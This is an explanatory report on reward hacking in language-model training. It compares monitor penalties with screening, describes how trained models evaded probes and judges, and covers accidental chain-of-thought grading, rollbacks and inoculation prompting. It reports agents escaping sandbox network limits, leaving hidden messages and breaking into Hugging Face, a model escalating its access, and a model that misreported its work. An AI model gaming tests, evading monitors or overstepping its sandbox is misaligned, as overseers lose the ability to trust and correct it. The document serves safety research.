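Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more hacks, but it could make this worse by giving reviewers more false alarms to clear. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with environment builders to make its flags more precise. It also rebuilt the review process during the freeze, so that a repaired environment needs a new certification before it is used in another run.

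## What happens when flagged attempts are penalised or left out?

Wong and colleagues compared penalties, which lower a flagged rollout's reward, with screening, which leaves the rollout out of the update. They used the LeetCode environment, where hacking takes over every unmonitored run on the standard puzzles.

### How each method changes the update

Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains three honest solutions, 12 honest failures and one hack, and the monitor flags only the hack. Wong and colleagues normally set the penalty equal to the 3.0 reward for passing the tests, so the hack's score falls from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as an honest failure. Screening instead excludes the hack from the group's mean and spread and prevents its advantage from affecting the weights, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy still applies to it.

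| Treatment of the hack | Advantage of an honest solution | Advantage of an honest failure | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.7 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Penalty of 4.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Screening | +2.0 | −0.5 | none |

The standard penalty gives a flagged hack the same reward as an ordinary failure, and a larger penalty gives it a lower reward. Screening leaves the flagged attempt out of training, so the hack is neither rewarded nor discouraged.

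If the group contains no honest solutions, the standard penalty gives the hack the same reward of 0.5 as the failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from the group. The standard penalty therefore discourages hacking only on puzzles that the model sometimes solves. With a penalty of 4.0, a single hack among 15 failures would get an advantage of −3.9.

Wong and colleagues don't count a rollout as a hack if it solves the puzzle and also overwrites the tests, so even a perfect monitor wouldn't flag it. The rollout earns the full reward, and the update reinforces the overwriting along with the solution. Penalising flagged rollouts counteracts this by discouraging overwriting when the solution is wrong. Screening removes those rollouts without discouraging the overwriting, so the habit can spread even if the monitor catches every hack.

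### The first comparison

In 2025, Wong and colleagues compared penalising flagged attempts with screening them out of training. They ran each method with each monitor three times, for 200 steps per run. With a perfect monitor, which used the real tests to identify hacks, the trained models hacked about 0% of the time under the penalty and 0.9% under screening.

Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results. A probe that labelled only 80% of rollouts correctly during training still ended with a 0% hacking rate when its flags triggered a penalty, and none of those runs contained more than three hacks among about 51,000 rollouts. The researchers also simulated a 90%-accurate monitor by flipping a tenth of the correct labels at random. When it was used as a penalty, the hacking rate averaged 15% because hacking became frequent in one of the three runs.

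They suggest that the probe may have responded to early signs of hacking that the perfect labels don't capture. Luck could also explain the difference. If a method has a one-in-three chance of a break-out in each run, three runs in a row will stay clean about 30% of the time.

Screening did worse with imperfect monitors. Hacking took over in one of the three runs with the probe and two of the three with a language-model judge. Across all monitors, four screening runs ended with hack rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

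Both methods can reduce coding skill, because an inaccurate monitor also flags honest work. A penalty then discourages good code, while screening leaves the model fewer examples to learn from. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more puzzles than models trained with a penalty. With a perfect monitor, both methods produced models that coded better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who wonder whether models waste effort on writing test functions even when there is nothing to exploit.

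### Why a few missed hacks can be enough

In most of these runs, either the monitor suppressed hacking completely or the hack rate rose to 40–60%. The simulated monitor's 15% average therefore doesn't represent any of its three runs. A developer who uses such a method is accepting a chance that the model will hack heavily, rather than a small amount of hacking in every model.

In the run that broke out, a few hacks slipped past the monitor around step 50. That was enough to lift the average reward for hacking above the average for all rollouts, and training began to favour it. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly 20% of rollouts. With so many, their average reward settled at the expected value:

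0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is less than an honest attempt earns on an average puzzle, but more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer, so hacking still paid on puzzles that the model couldn't solve. The same arithmetic gives a general condition for hacking to earn less than honest work:

penalty × (recall − false-alarm rate) > 3 × (1 − honest solve rate)

The left side is the expected extra penalty for a hack, and the right side is the extra reward. For the 90%-accurate monitor with the standard penalty, the left side is 2.4. The right side is 1.95 if the model solves 35% of the puzzles, but 3.0 on a puzzle it never solves. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would bring the left side to 3.2, which is enough for every puzzle, but honest rollouts that the monitor wrongly flags would also lose more.

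While hacks are rare, luck also matters more than averages suggest. On a puzzle with no honest solutions, a caught hack gets an advantage of zero under the standard penalty, but a missed one gets +3.9, so nine catches do nothing to offset one miss. False alarms make this slightly worse. A wrongly flagged failure scores −2.5, which lowers the average and gives even a caught hack a small positive advantage.

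In the earlier illustration of steady growth, a run produces about 23 hacks before the hack rate reaches 1%. A monitor that catches 90% of them would miss about two. How the run ends could depend on whether those two fall on easy or hard puzzles. The monitor's count also gives poor warning of this kind of break-out, because the hacks that spread are the ones it misses. Held-out tests that don't feed into the reward would give an independent check.

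Screening can fail in a similar way. In one run, the probe became less accurate and began removing more than half of the rollouts. Honest solutions were already scarce, so the few hacks that the probe missed dominated the rollouts left for each update. In another run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was often wrong.

### More runs and more realistic monitors

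The 2026 version of the study gives less reason for confidence. Wong and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, for 400 steps each, and hacking broke out in four of the ten runs that used screening with perfect labels. The earlier 0.9% came from only three runs. Even if each run had a 40% chance of hacking, all three would avoid it about 22% of the time.

Screening removed every full hack in these break-outs. In most of the remaining rollouts, the model either overwrote the tests and also solved the puzzle, or tried to overwrite them and failed. It had learned to try overwriting the tests without ever being rewarded for a full hack.

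Penalties based on realistic monitors also failed to keep most runs from ending in hacking. The new probe was trained on examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance instead of hacked code, as might happen if a developer didn't know which hack to expect. On a test set from the coding environment, it caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest answers. The judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67% and flagged 3.5%. Models trained against the probe finished slightly worse at coding than before training, and those trained against the judge finished only slightly better.

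The condition above helps explain this. Its left side is about 1.2 for the probe and 1.9 for the judge, and its right side is 1.95 at a 35% solve rate. Hacking was therefore rewarded about as well as honest work under the judge and much better under the probe, before the model had learned any new way to avoid either detector.

But the expected reward doesn't fully determine how well a monitor suppresses hacking. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy also has an expected reward of 1.2, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well as the probe. Its mistakes were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit, whereas a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack each time. The researchers conclude that robustness may matter more than accuracy measured before training. Stronger judges, for example, scored about the same as weaker ones before training but stayed more accurate during it. Models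 trained against one of the stronger judges, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B.

### Does training against a monitor teach concealment?

The main objection to penalties is that a model can avoid them in two ways, by giving up the hack or by hiding it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* recalls the company's earlier finding, published in 2025, that models penalised for what they write in their reasoning can keep misbehaving while leaving out the incriminating thoughts. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

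Something similar may have happened in Wong and colleagues' 2025 runs with monitors that never saw any reasoning. In runs that ended up hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In the other runs it fell slightly or rose. There were too few runs to show whether the model had learned to evade the monitor.

The larger study makes a stronger case. It distinguishes two kinds of evasion:

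- In semantic evasion, the model writes hacks of a kind that the monitor already tends to miss.
- In representation evasion, the model's internal activity changes so that a probe gives the same text a lower score. Researchers can measure this by running the text through both the trained model and the original one and comparing the probe's scores.

In every tracked set of probe-penalty runs, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion appeared only after hacking had become common. This favours acting early, because a probe is more reliable before hacking becomes common. The probe affected training only by lowering the model's reward when it fired, so representation evasion doesn't require training directly on the probe's internal calculations.

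Judges were vulnerable to simpler tricks. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code was 5% in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with a judge's penalty. The share with replacement tests that print neatly labelled examples rose from 5% to 21%. Each trick was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so none explains much by itself.

A second judge may not be an effective safeguard. On the first three runs trained with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points. The judges may share weaknesses, or the prompt they all used may have been inadequate.

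The most worrying example comes from a run in which the model never hacked. The probe's threshold was very sensitive, so it began by flagging about 60% of rollouts, all of them honest. Over 400 steps, the flags fell to almost none as the model's internal activity shifted away from what the probe detects. The probe caught 89% of hacks in a separate test set before the run, but only 48% afterwards. A developer who looked only at the rollouts would have seen a clean run with fewer and fewer false alarms. If a new hack had appeared later, the probe would have missed about half the rollouts that used it.

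### Choosing how hard to push

One reply to this objection is to control how much of the reward comes from the monitor. Wong and colleagues measure this with what they call monitor reward dominance, the average over the first 20 steps of

size of the penalty / (reward for format + reward for correctness)

Higher dominance correlated with less hacking (−0.65) but also with somewhat more representation evasion. Halving the penalty, or using a threshold so strict that the monitor rarely fired, didn't reduce hacking. In these runs, occasional small penalties didn't outweigh the reward, so the model could keep hacking without evading the monitor.

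At the other extreme, the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so almost every answer lost some reward. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving puzzles and gave useless answers, such as a program that prints "Hello, world!". A useless answer that the probe doesn't flag scores higher than an honest failure that it does flag. These runs have a hack rate of zero, so developers also need to check the honest solve rate.

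Screening with probes completely prevented representation evasion, though some runs still hacked by exploiting the probe's existing blind spots. Screening brought no benefit with judges. The researchers recommend screening with probes at a threshold low enough to also catch most attempted hacks, even if that means more false alarms. The lower threshold addresses the weakness that caused break-outs under perfect labels.

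They tested their advice on two other tasks, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either probe screening or a stronger judge. In the first task, Qwen3-4B answers medical questions and gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The original probe penalty made no difference. The redesigned version cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and reduced performance by 1.2 points. A redesigned judge cut hacking by a similar amount without reducing performance.

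In the second task, the model writes short biographies, and the faulty reward counts detail twice. Without a monitor, the model learned to invent facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The redesigned judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the redesigned probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in advance testing, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking became the dominant behaviour.

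Wong and colleagues state in their conference abstract that better monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the later full text, they say only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training. Either way, the improvements depended on knowing the loophole well enough to measure the result, and a developer facing an unfamiliar hack wouldn't have that knowledge.

### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

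A developer can also use the monitor only as an alarm. If flags never affect the update, caught and missed hacks get the same reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. Under screening, evasion still helps, because a caught hack gets no reward and a missed one gets full reward. The drawback of an alarm is that training keeps rewarding the hack until someone intervenes. In the earlier illustration, an alarm at a 1% hack rate leaves 21 to 46 steps before half of the rollouts are hacks.

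After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier there, which it says it modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. Anthropic doesn't explain the modification or report how well it worked, so outsiders can't tell whether it solves the problem. The classifier looks for escape attempts, which are only one kind of misbehaviour that a flawed task might reward.

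Even an alarm can create some pressure to conceal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the reward hacking a developer observes may push a model towards forms more likely to escape detection. If developers discard every checkpoint that triggers an alarm, the checkpoints they keep will include those whose hacks the alarm can't detect. This pressure should be much weaker than a penalty's, since developers make a handful of such decisions in a run while a penalty can affect hundreds of rollouts at every step.

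Another approach doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to evade one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a penalty for changing how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but leaves its answers free to change. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's original understanding of the task. In three tasks, it kept hack rates below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. The method would be especially useful against hacks that nobody has found yet, if it also works in large and varied training runs.

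### Accidental training on reasoning

Concealment matters most in a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic try not to let this reasoning affect the reward, but both have sometimes failed.

Redwood Research describes Anthropic's mistakes in more detail, drawing on the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and other documents. A technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic now requires rewards and environments to follow a common specification and has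 added technical protections against repeating the mistake.

Redwood argues that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. A sample of that size has an over 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode, but only about a 1% chance if the error affects 0.01% of episodes. Redwood therefore also suggests an automated test that edits the reasoning, keeps the rest of the rollout the same and checks whether the reward changes.

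The damage is hard to assess afterwards. If the model's reasoning contains no plan to cheat, developers can't tell whether the model had no such plan or had learned not to write it down. A search of the reasoning for early signs of hacking could then find nothing while hacking spreads. Later models might also learn to leave such plans out if developers train them on the affected model's reasoning.

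Using a new automated check, OpenAI found the same mistake in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's tests showed no clear loss of monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models.

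The review describes one way the tests could miss a problem. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalises only those rollouts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. A new hack is about equally rare at the start of a run, so its first traces in the reasoning could disappear in the same way.

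A penalty applied only to hacked code might also teach the model to stop mentioning hacks in its reasoning, even if graders never see that reasoning. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can change its reasoning too, and thinks this effect could matter more than the small amount of reasoning that OpenAI accidentally graded.

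## What do repairing the environment and returning to an earlier checkpoint achieve?

Penalties and screening leave the flawed task in the run and depend on a monitor to keep the model from being rewarded for exploiting it. Patching the environment removes the flaw, and rolling back to an earlier checkpoint undoes the training steps in which the model learned to exploit it. A developer who discovers a hack can patch and continue, roll back and patch, or roll back without patching.

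| Response | What stays in the weights | What the run rewards afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and continue | Everything learned so far, including the hack and anything that spread from it | Honest work, unless the model finds another flaw |
| Roll back and patch | Only what the model had learned by the chosen checkpoint | Honest work, unless the model finds another flaw |
| Roll back without patching | Only what the model had learned by the chosen checkpoint | The same hack as before |

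In the LeetCode environment, where the model overwrites run_tests(), a simple patch would be to define the real function after running the model's answer, so that it replaces the model's version. A hacked answer would then earn 0.5 for compiling, the same as an honest failure. A perfect monitor with Wong and colleagues' standard penalty would produce the same rewards, but the patch needs no monitor and can't wrongly punish honest work.

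Like that penalty, the patch doesn't discourage the hack on puzzles that none of the 16 rollouts solves. This limitation matters more when the patch comes late. Suppose honest attempts succeed 35% of the time on every puzzle. If 1% of rollouts are hacks when the developer repairs the tests, nearly every group of 16 contains an honest success for the model to learn from. If 99% are hacks, only about 5% of groups do, so the model changes slowly at first in the repaired environment. If the developer removes the task instead of repairing it, the hack may never fail during training.

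Returning to an earlier checkpoint without repairing the environment mostly just delays the hacking. Hacking took over in all ten of the unmonitored runs on the standard puzzles, so a restarted run would probably end the same way. In the earlier illustration of steady growth, a model restarted from step 20 would set off a 1% alarm again about four steps later. Onset varies a lot between identical runs, so hacking might start later after a restart, but I think this is useful only as a stopgap while someone looks for the flaw, or together with another change such as a penalty or easier puzzles.

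### Anthropic's three-day rollback

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing two odd habits. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, a habit that had spread from environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer to environments whose prompts didn't. The model also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

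Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again. Anthropic doesn't say what those changes were. I suspect that the notes earned reward by swaying a grader, and that the honesty reward gave credit for caveats whether or not they made an answer more honest. If so, better unit tests wouldn't have fixed either problem.

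The researchers noticed both habits in the model's writing, and counting overwritten tests would not have revealed either one. The notes were also a mild case of generalization, because the model had begun writing for a reviewer on tasks that gave no sign of one. Anthropic responded to this without waiting for anything more serious.

Anthropic reported no comparison run, so it's unclear how much the rollback added to the repairs. To find out, Anthropic would have had to train a second copy from the latest checkpoint in the repaired environments and compare the two models. The second copy might have kept a tendency to tailor its behavior to graders, or it might have lost both habits within a few days. Anthropic also doesn't say how often either habit occurred or how it established that the model hadn't yet learned them at the chosen checkpoint.

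The run did contain other hacking. For the Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. In about 0.05% of all training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut the task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In about 0.2%, the model escalated its access to the computer it was working on after being blocked. Even at these low rates, a million episodes would include about 100 successful downloads, and training could reinforce each one that earned a reward.

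In a few episodes, the model's internal activity also included reasoning about how a grader would score its work, which didn't appear in its written reasoning. In one episode, this included how to disguise actions from the grader. Some of these episodes may come from the three days that Anthropic discarded.

On coding tasks that have no honest solution, the finished model hacked less often than any of Anthropic's earlier models. The rollback may have contributed, but Anthropic adjusted the training at several points in response to reckless behaviour by earlier versions, so the rollback's effect cannot be isolated.

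Anthropic didn't notice the tendency to hack in Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a year before the rollback, until late in training. By then, returning to a checkpoint from before the hacking would presumably have meant repeating much of the run. A developer can't simply subtract the updates that rewarded hacks, because every later update started from the weights they produced. A commenter on the forum post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic* makes this point about Mythos, arguing that the options depend heavily on how soon someone finds the problem.

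### A loophole that OpenAI closed while keeping the model

A patch can achieve little when the model stays the same, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in May and June on several research models that the company didn't plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many had no internet access. They found that they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, which supplied their software packages, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

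Artifactory broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and brought up a rebuilt service early on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the notes. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day. Less than 48 hours after the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again. Later on 8 July they restored the message board, this time by putting messages in directory names. Within a week of the rebuild they had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

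The model behind most of this activity had trained while the original loophole was open. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common over a run that contributed to the model. Some of those attempts had earned reward. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden software library only by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs. It gained access to the library's files, copied them into its answer and got a high score. The July repairs closed particular routes through Artifactory, but they couldn't remove what the model had learned about looking for such routes.

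I wouldn't treat this as a clean test of patching and continuing. OpenAI doesn't describe any further training between the repair and the new break-out, so the model had little or no chance to unlearn the behaviour. The evaluation also encouraged the behaviour. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from that group. A model with no experience of the loophole might also have searched for a way around an impossible task, and OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with such a model.

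After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs, but its published list of responses doesn't include a rollback. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". According to the blog thezvi, this implies that either OpenAI didn't revert the other models that had access to the message board or the problem extends beyond models with that access. Anthropic seems to be the only developer that has publicly described rolling back a frontier run because of hacking.

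OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. It is also introducing severity thresholds for whether to contain a problem immediately, act during training or leave the repair until the next run, but it hasn't published them. Leaving a repair until the next run protects the next model, but the current one keeps training with the flaw in place.

### Choosing a checkpoint

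Rolling back to the last checkpoint before the alarm may be a mistake, even though it loses the least work. The growth illustration shows why. Suppose the alarm sounds at a hack rate of 1% and the training program saves a checkpoint every 20 steps.

| Growth of the hack | Alarm | Last checkpoint before the alarm | The checkpoint before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Step 24 | Step 20, hack rate 0.66% | Step 0, hack rate 0.09% |
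| Accelerating | Step 49 | Step 40, hack rate 0.48% | Step 20, hack rate 0.18% |

With steady growth, the model at step 20 hacks about seven times as often as it did at the start. The run has produced about 15 hacks by then, and any that monitors missed have earned full reward. Nothing would have looked wrong at the time, because at that rate a step of 256 rollouts contains fewer than two hacks on average, and nearly one step in five contains none. If growth accelerates, the model at the last checkpoint hacks somewhat less often, but still at about five times the starting rate.

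Detecting a hack early lets developers return to an earlier checkpoint without losing much training. Returning to step 0 instead of step 20 means repeating 20 more steps, or 5% of a 400-step run. If nobody noticed the hack until step 350, returning to step 20 would discard 330 steps, and a developer would be strongly tempted to pick a later checkpoint or to patch the environment and continue training.

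Developers can also test the candidate checkpoints by sampling new rollouts from each. They now know what the hack looks like, so they can check these rollouts with a narrow rule that raises far fewer false alarms than a general monitor. In 2,560 rollouts, they should find about 17 hacks at a rate of 0.66% and only two or three at the starting rate. Running the rule over stored rollouts takes even less compute. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly used what it had learned to improve its monitors and ran them over millions of earlier rollouts.

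A checkpoint with a low rate of one hack may still have other problems. A rule that matches only successful hacks would miss failed attempts like those early in Wu and Tang's runs, and reward-seeking may start before any hacking does. Picking the checkpoint with the fewest flags would also favour hacks that the monitor can't detect.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can't remove every bad trait. Claude Mythos 5's tendency to explain away signs that it was attacking real systems didn't grow during reinforcement learning, so an earlier checkpoint from the same run would probably have had it too. The tendency also had no single root cause, so there was no particular environment to repair. In such cases developers have to add training, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments reduced the trait in a separate evaluation.

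### The freeze of April 2026

Anthropic's largest repair effort, the month-long freeze on changes to its production environments, addressed the backlog of unvetted environments and the accidental training on written reasoning, rather than a single hack. While tracing the accidental training to several misconfigurations, staff found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software during the freeze, and Anthropic asked the people who built each environment to test and fix it.

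Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix and held them back until they were fixed. It doesn't give the total, but in a mix of 1,000 that would be more than 100 environments, compared with the 80 hackable ones Anthropic later used to turn an Opus-class model into a determined reward hacker. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since some of the flagged environments were broken rather than hackable and the sound ones would have diluted the effect of the rest. But the share flagged does suggest that patching hacks one at a time, as people noticed them, would have left many others in place.

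The freeze changed the incentives for later training but not the weights of any model that had already trained on the flawed environments. Anthropic suspects that its investment in quality control prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in that quality control contributed to the summer's incidents. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic hasn't tested them by training one model on the old mix of environments and another on the repaired mix.

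A backlog of flawed environments can grow so quickly that a freeze on additions becomes attractive. Suppose developers add 100 environments a week, 10% of them have flaws, and reviewers can repair eight a week. The backlog then grows by two a week. If production doubles and nothing else changes, it grows by 12 a week, six times as fast. Stopping all additions for five weeks would let the reviewers clear 40 flawed environments, but the backlog would start growing again when production resumed.

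Anthropic's new rule addresses part of this by requiring a repaired environment to get a fresh certificate before it can enter a run. Environments with flagged flaws now stay out of training while they await repair, so slow repairs cause a shortage of tasks instead of leaving those environments in the run. The rule doesn't help with flaws that nobody has flagged. Anthropic admits that it still misses some, and it expects hacking to get harder to monitor and reduce as models advance.

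OpenAI describes similar difficulties. Its runs are large enough, and its infrastructure unstable enough, that it can't easily ensure every task has a legitimate solution. On 8 May 2026, for example, it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time and attacked Artifactory to try to get online.

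Someone could repair that task by supplying the files. A developer who can't find every broken task can also change how the training rewards a model for handling one. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, but a model might learn to game the new reward by declaring difficult tasks broken, much as Mythos Preview learned to add excessive disclaimers.

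### Discarding the whole model

The most drastic response is to abandon the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, but its search tool returned unrelated results. It found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used that system to send questions to a public chatbot.

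OpenAI stopped the run, closed the network gap with two independent layers of blocking and decided never to resume training that model, even though the existing reward already penalised the behaviour correctly. If a correct reward were enough, OpenAI could have resumed training once the gap was closed. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose not to. It may have doubted that the penalty would remove the behaviour, or it may have been cautious about a very capable model so soon after the Hugging Face incident.

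Stopping the run also took longer than planned. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In the small LeetCode runs, where 400 steps take about 49 hours, that delay would amount to about 20 steps, nearly all of the 21-step warning that a 1% alarm gives if hacking accelerates as in the illustration. Steps in a frontier run may be much slower, but developers still need to know in advance who can stop a run and how.

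Broader pauses have taken much more time than the three days that Anthropic gave up. OpenAI paused training on all its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while its largest planned run remained on hold. These pauses were mainly for security work, so they don't show how long it takes to fix a hack. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) of the work it covers. That is a large, permanent increase, but it may be worthwhile if it lets a developer lose days of training instead of a whole model.

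On 28 September, OpenAI said it was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story on CNA. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

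GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, and less prone to what the company calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and keeping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. Training that rewards persistence could plausibly have caused both the improvement and the overreach. But OpenAI hasn't linked either regression to reward hacking, and it hasn't said when the regressions appeared during training or whether an earlier checkpoint would have passed the tests.

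Tests at the end of training kept an unreliable model from the public, but they couldn't save the work that had gone into it. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and for that it needs to know which part of the training made this one more deceptive. A series of tested checkpoints would help narrow that down, whereas a failed test on the finished model shows only that something went wrong.

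## Can telling the model that hacking is allowed stop the spread?

Patching and rollback both depend on someone finding the flaw. Inoculation prompting instead tells the model during training that hacking is allowed, and leaves the flawed task and its reward unchanged.

Two teams published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether it stops a model from learning a bad habit while it learns a useful skill. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, looked more closely at emergent misalignment and at why the method works. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In a reinforcement learning run, the method goes like this:

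1. The developer writes several instructions that allow or request the hack and tries them on the untrained model. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the one that produces the most hacking.
2. The training program adds that instruction to every prompt.
3. The model attempts the tasks and the grader scores them as usual. The update makes high-scoring answers more likely in response to prompts that contain the instruction.
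4. The developer removes the instruction before testing or using the model, and can add one that asks for honest solutions.

In the LeetCode environment, the added instruction might be: "Your only task is to make run_tests() finish without an error. You may replace the function." Researchers have used equally direct instructions in real experiments. Jose and Stastny told their model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and Wichers and colleagues asked for code that "should only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs".

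### Why permission might help

A model that cheats against its user's wishes is behaving like a dishonest assistant, so rewarding the cheating may strengthen dishonesty in general. If the user has allowed the hack, an obedient assistant would also write the same code, so rewarding it may do much less to strengthen dishonesty.

Tan and colleagues also give an explanation that doesn't involve character. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put little pressure on the model to change its general choice of language.

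Telling the model that hacking is allowed can weaken training's push toward hacking. In supervised training, the push on the target token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first token of a hack has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If permission raises the probability to 80%, the push falls to 0.2, and much of what the model still learns can depend on the instruction being there.

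The content of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues found that a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the insecure code gave no protection. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, did much worse than instructions to hack. Small wording changes can matter too. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

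Choosing the instruction that produces the most bad behaviour before training worked in four of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. It failed for Qwen 2 base, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. None of the instructions made that model hack before training, but they still reduced the hacking it learned.

### Less hacking or less spread?

Inoculation prompting can aim to stop the model from hacking once the instruction is removed, or to keep the hacking from spreading to other misbehaviour, even if the model still hacks.

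Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on hacked answers and on odd tastes in art and music, each time with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Emergent misalignment fell substantially in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow habit they were trained on when the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the habit persisted because the instruction described malice rather than the habit itself.

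Most studies measure only one of the two outcomes. Anthropic's 2025 study measured the spread. For that study, the table relies on the description in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Training | Hacking without the instruction | Wider misbehaviour without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Supervised, several small models | Reduced | Not the focus |
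| Tan and colleagues | Supervised, mainly GPT-4.1 | Habit remained | Much reduced |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, two Qwen models | Almost none | Not measured |
| Wong and colleagues (2025) | Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B | From low to almost complete, depending on the run | Not measured |
| Golechha and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, Olmo 7B | Not reported | Highest on two tests under inoculation prompts |
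| Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning, Llama 70B | Not reported | About the same as in models that never hacked |
| Anthropic (2025) | Reinforcement learning, Claude | Not examined | Reduced by 75–90% |

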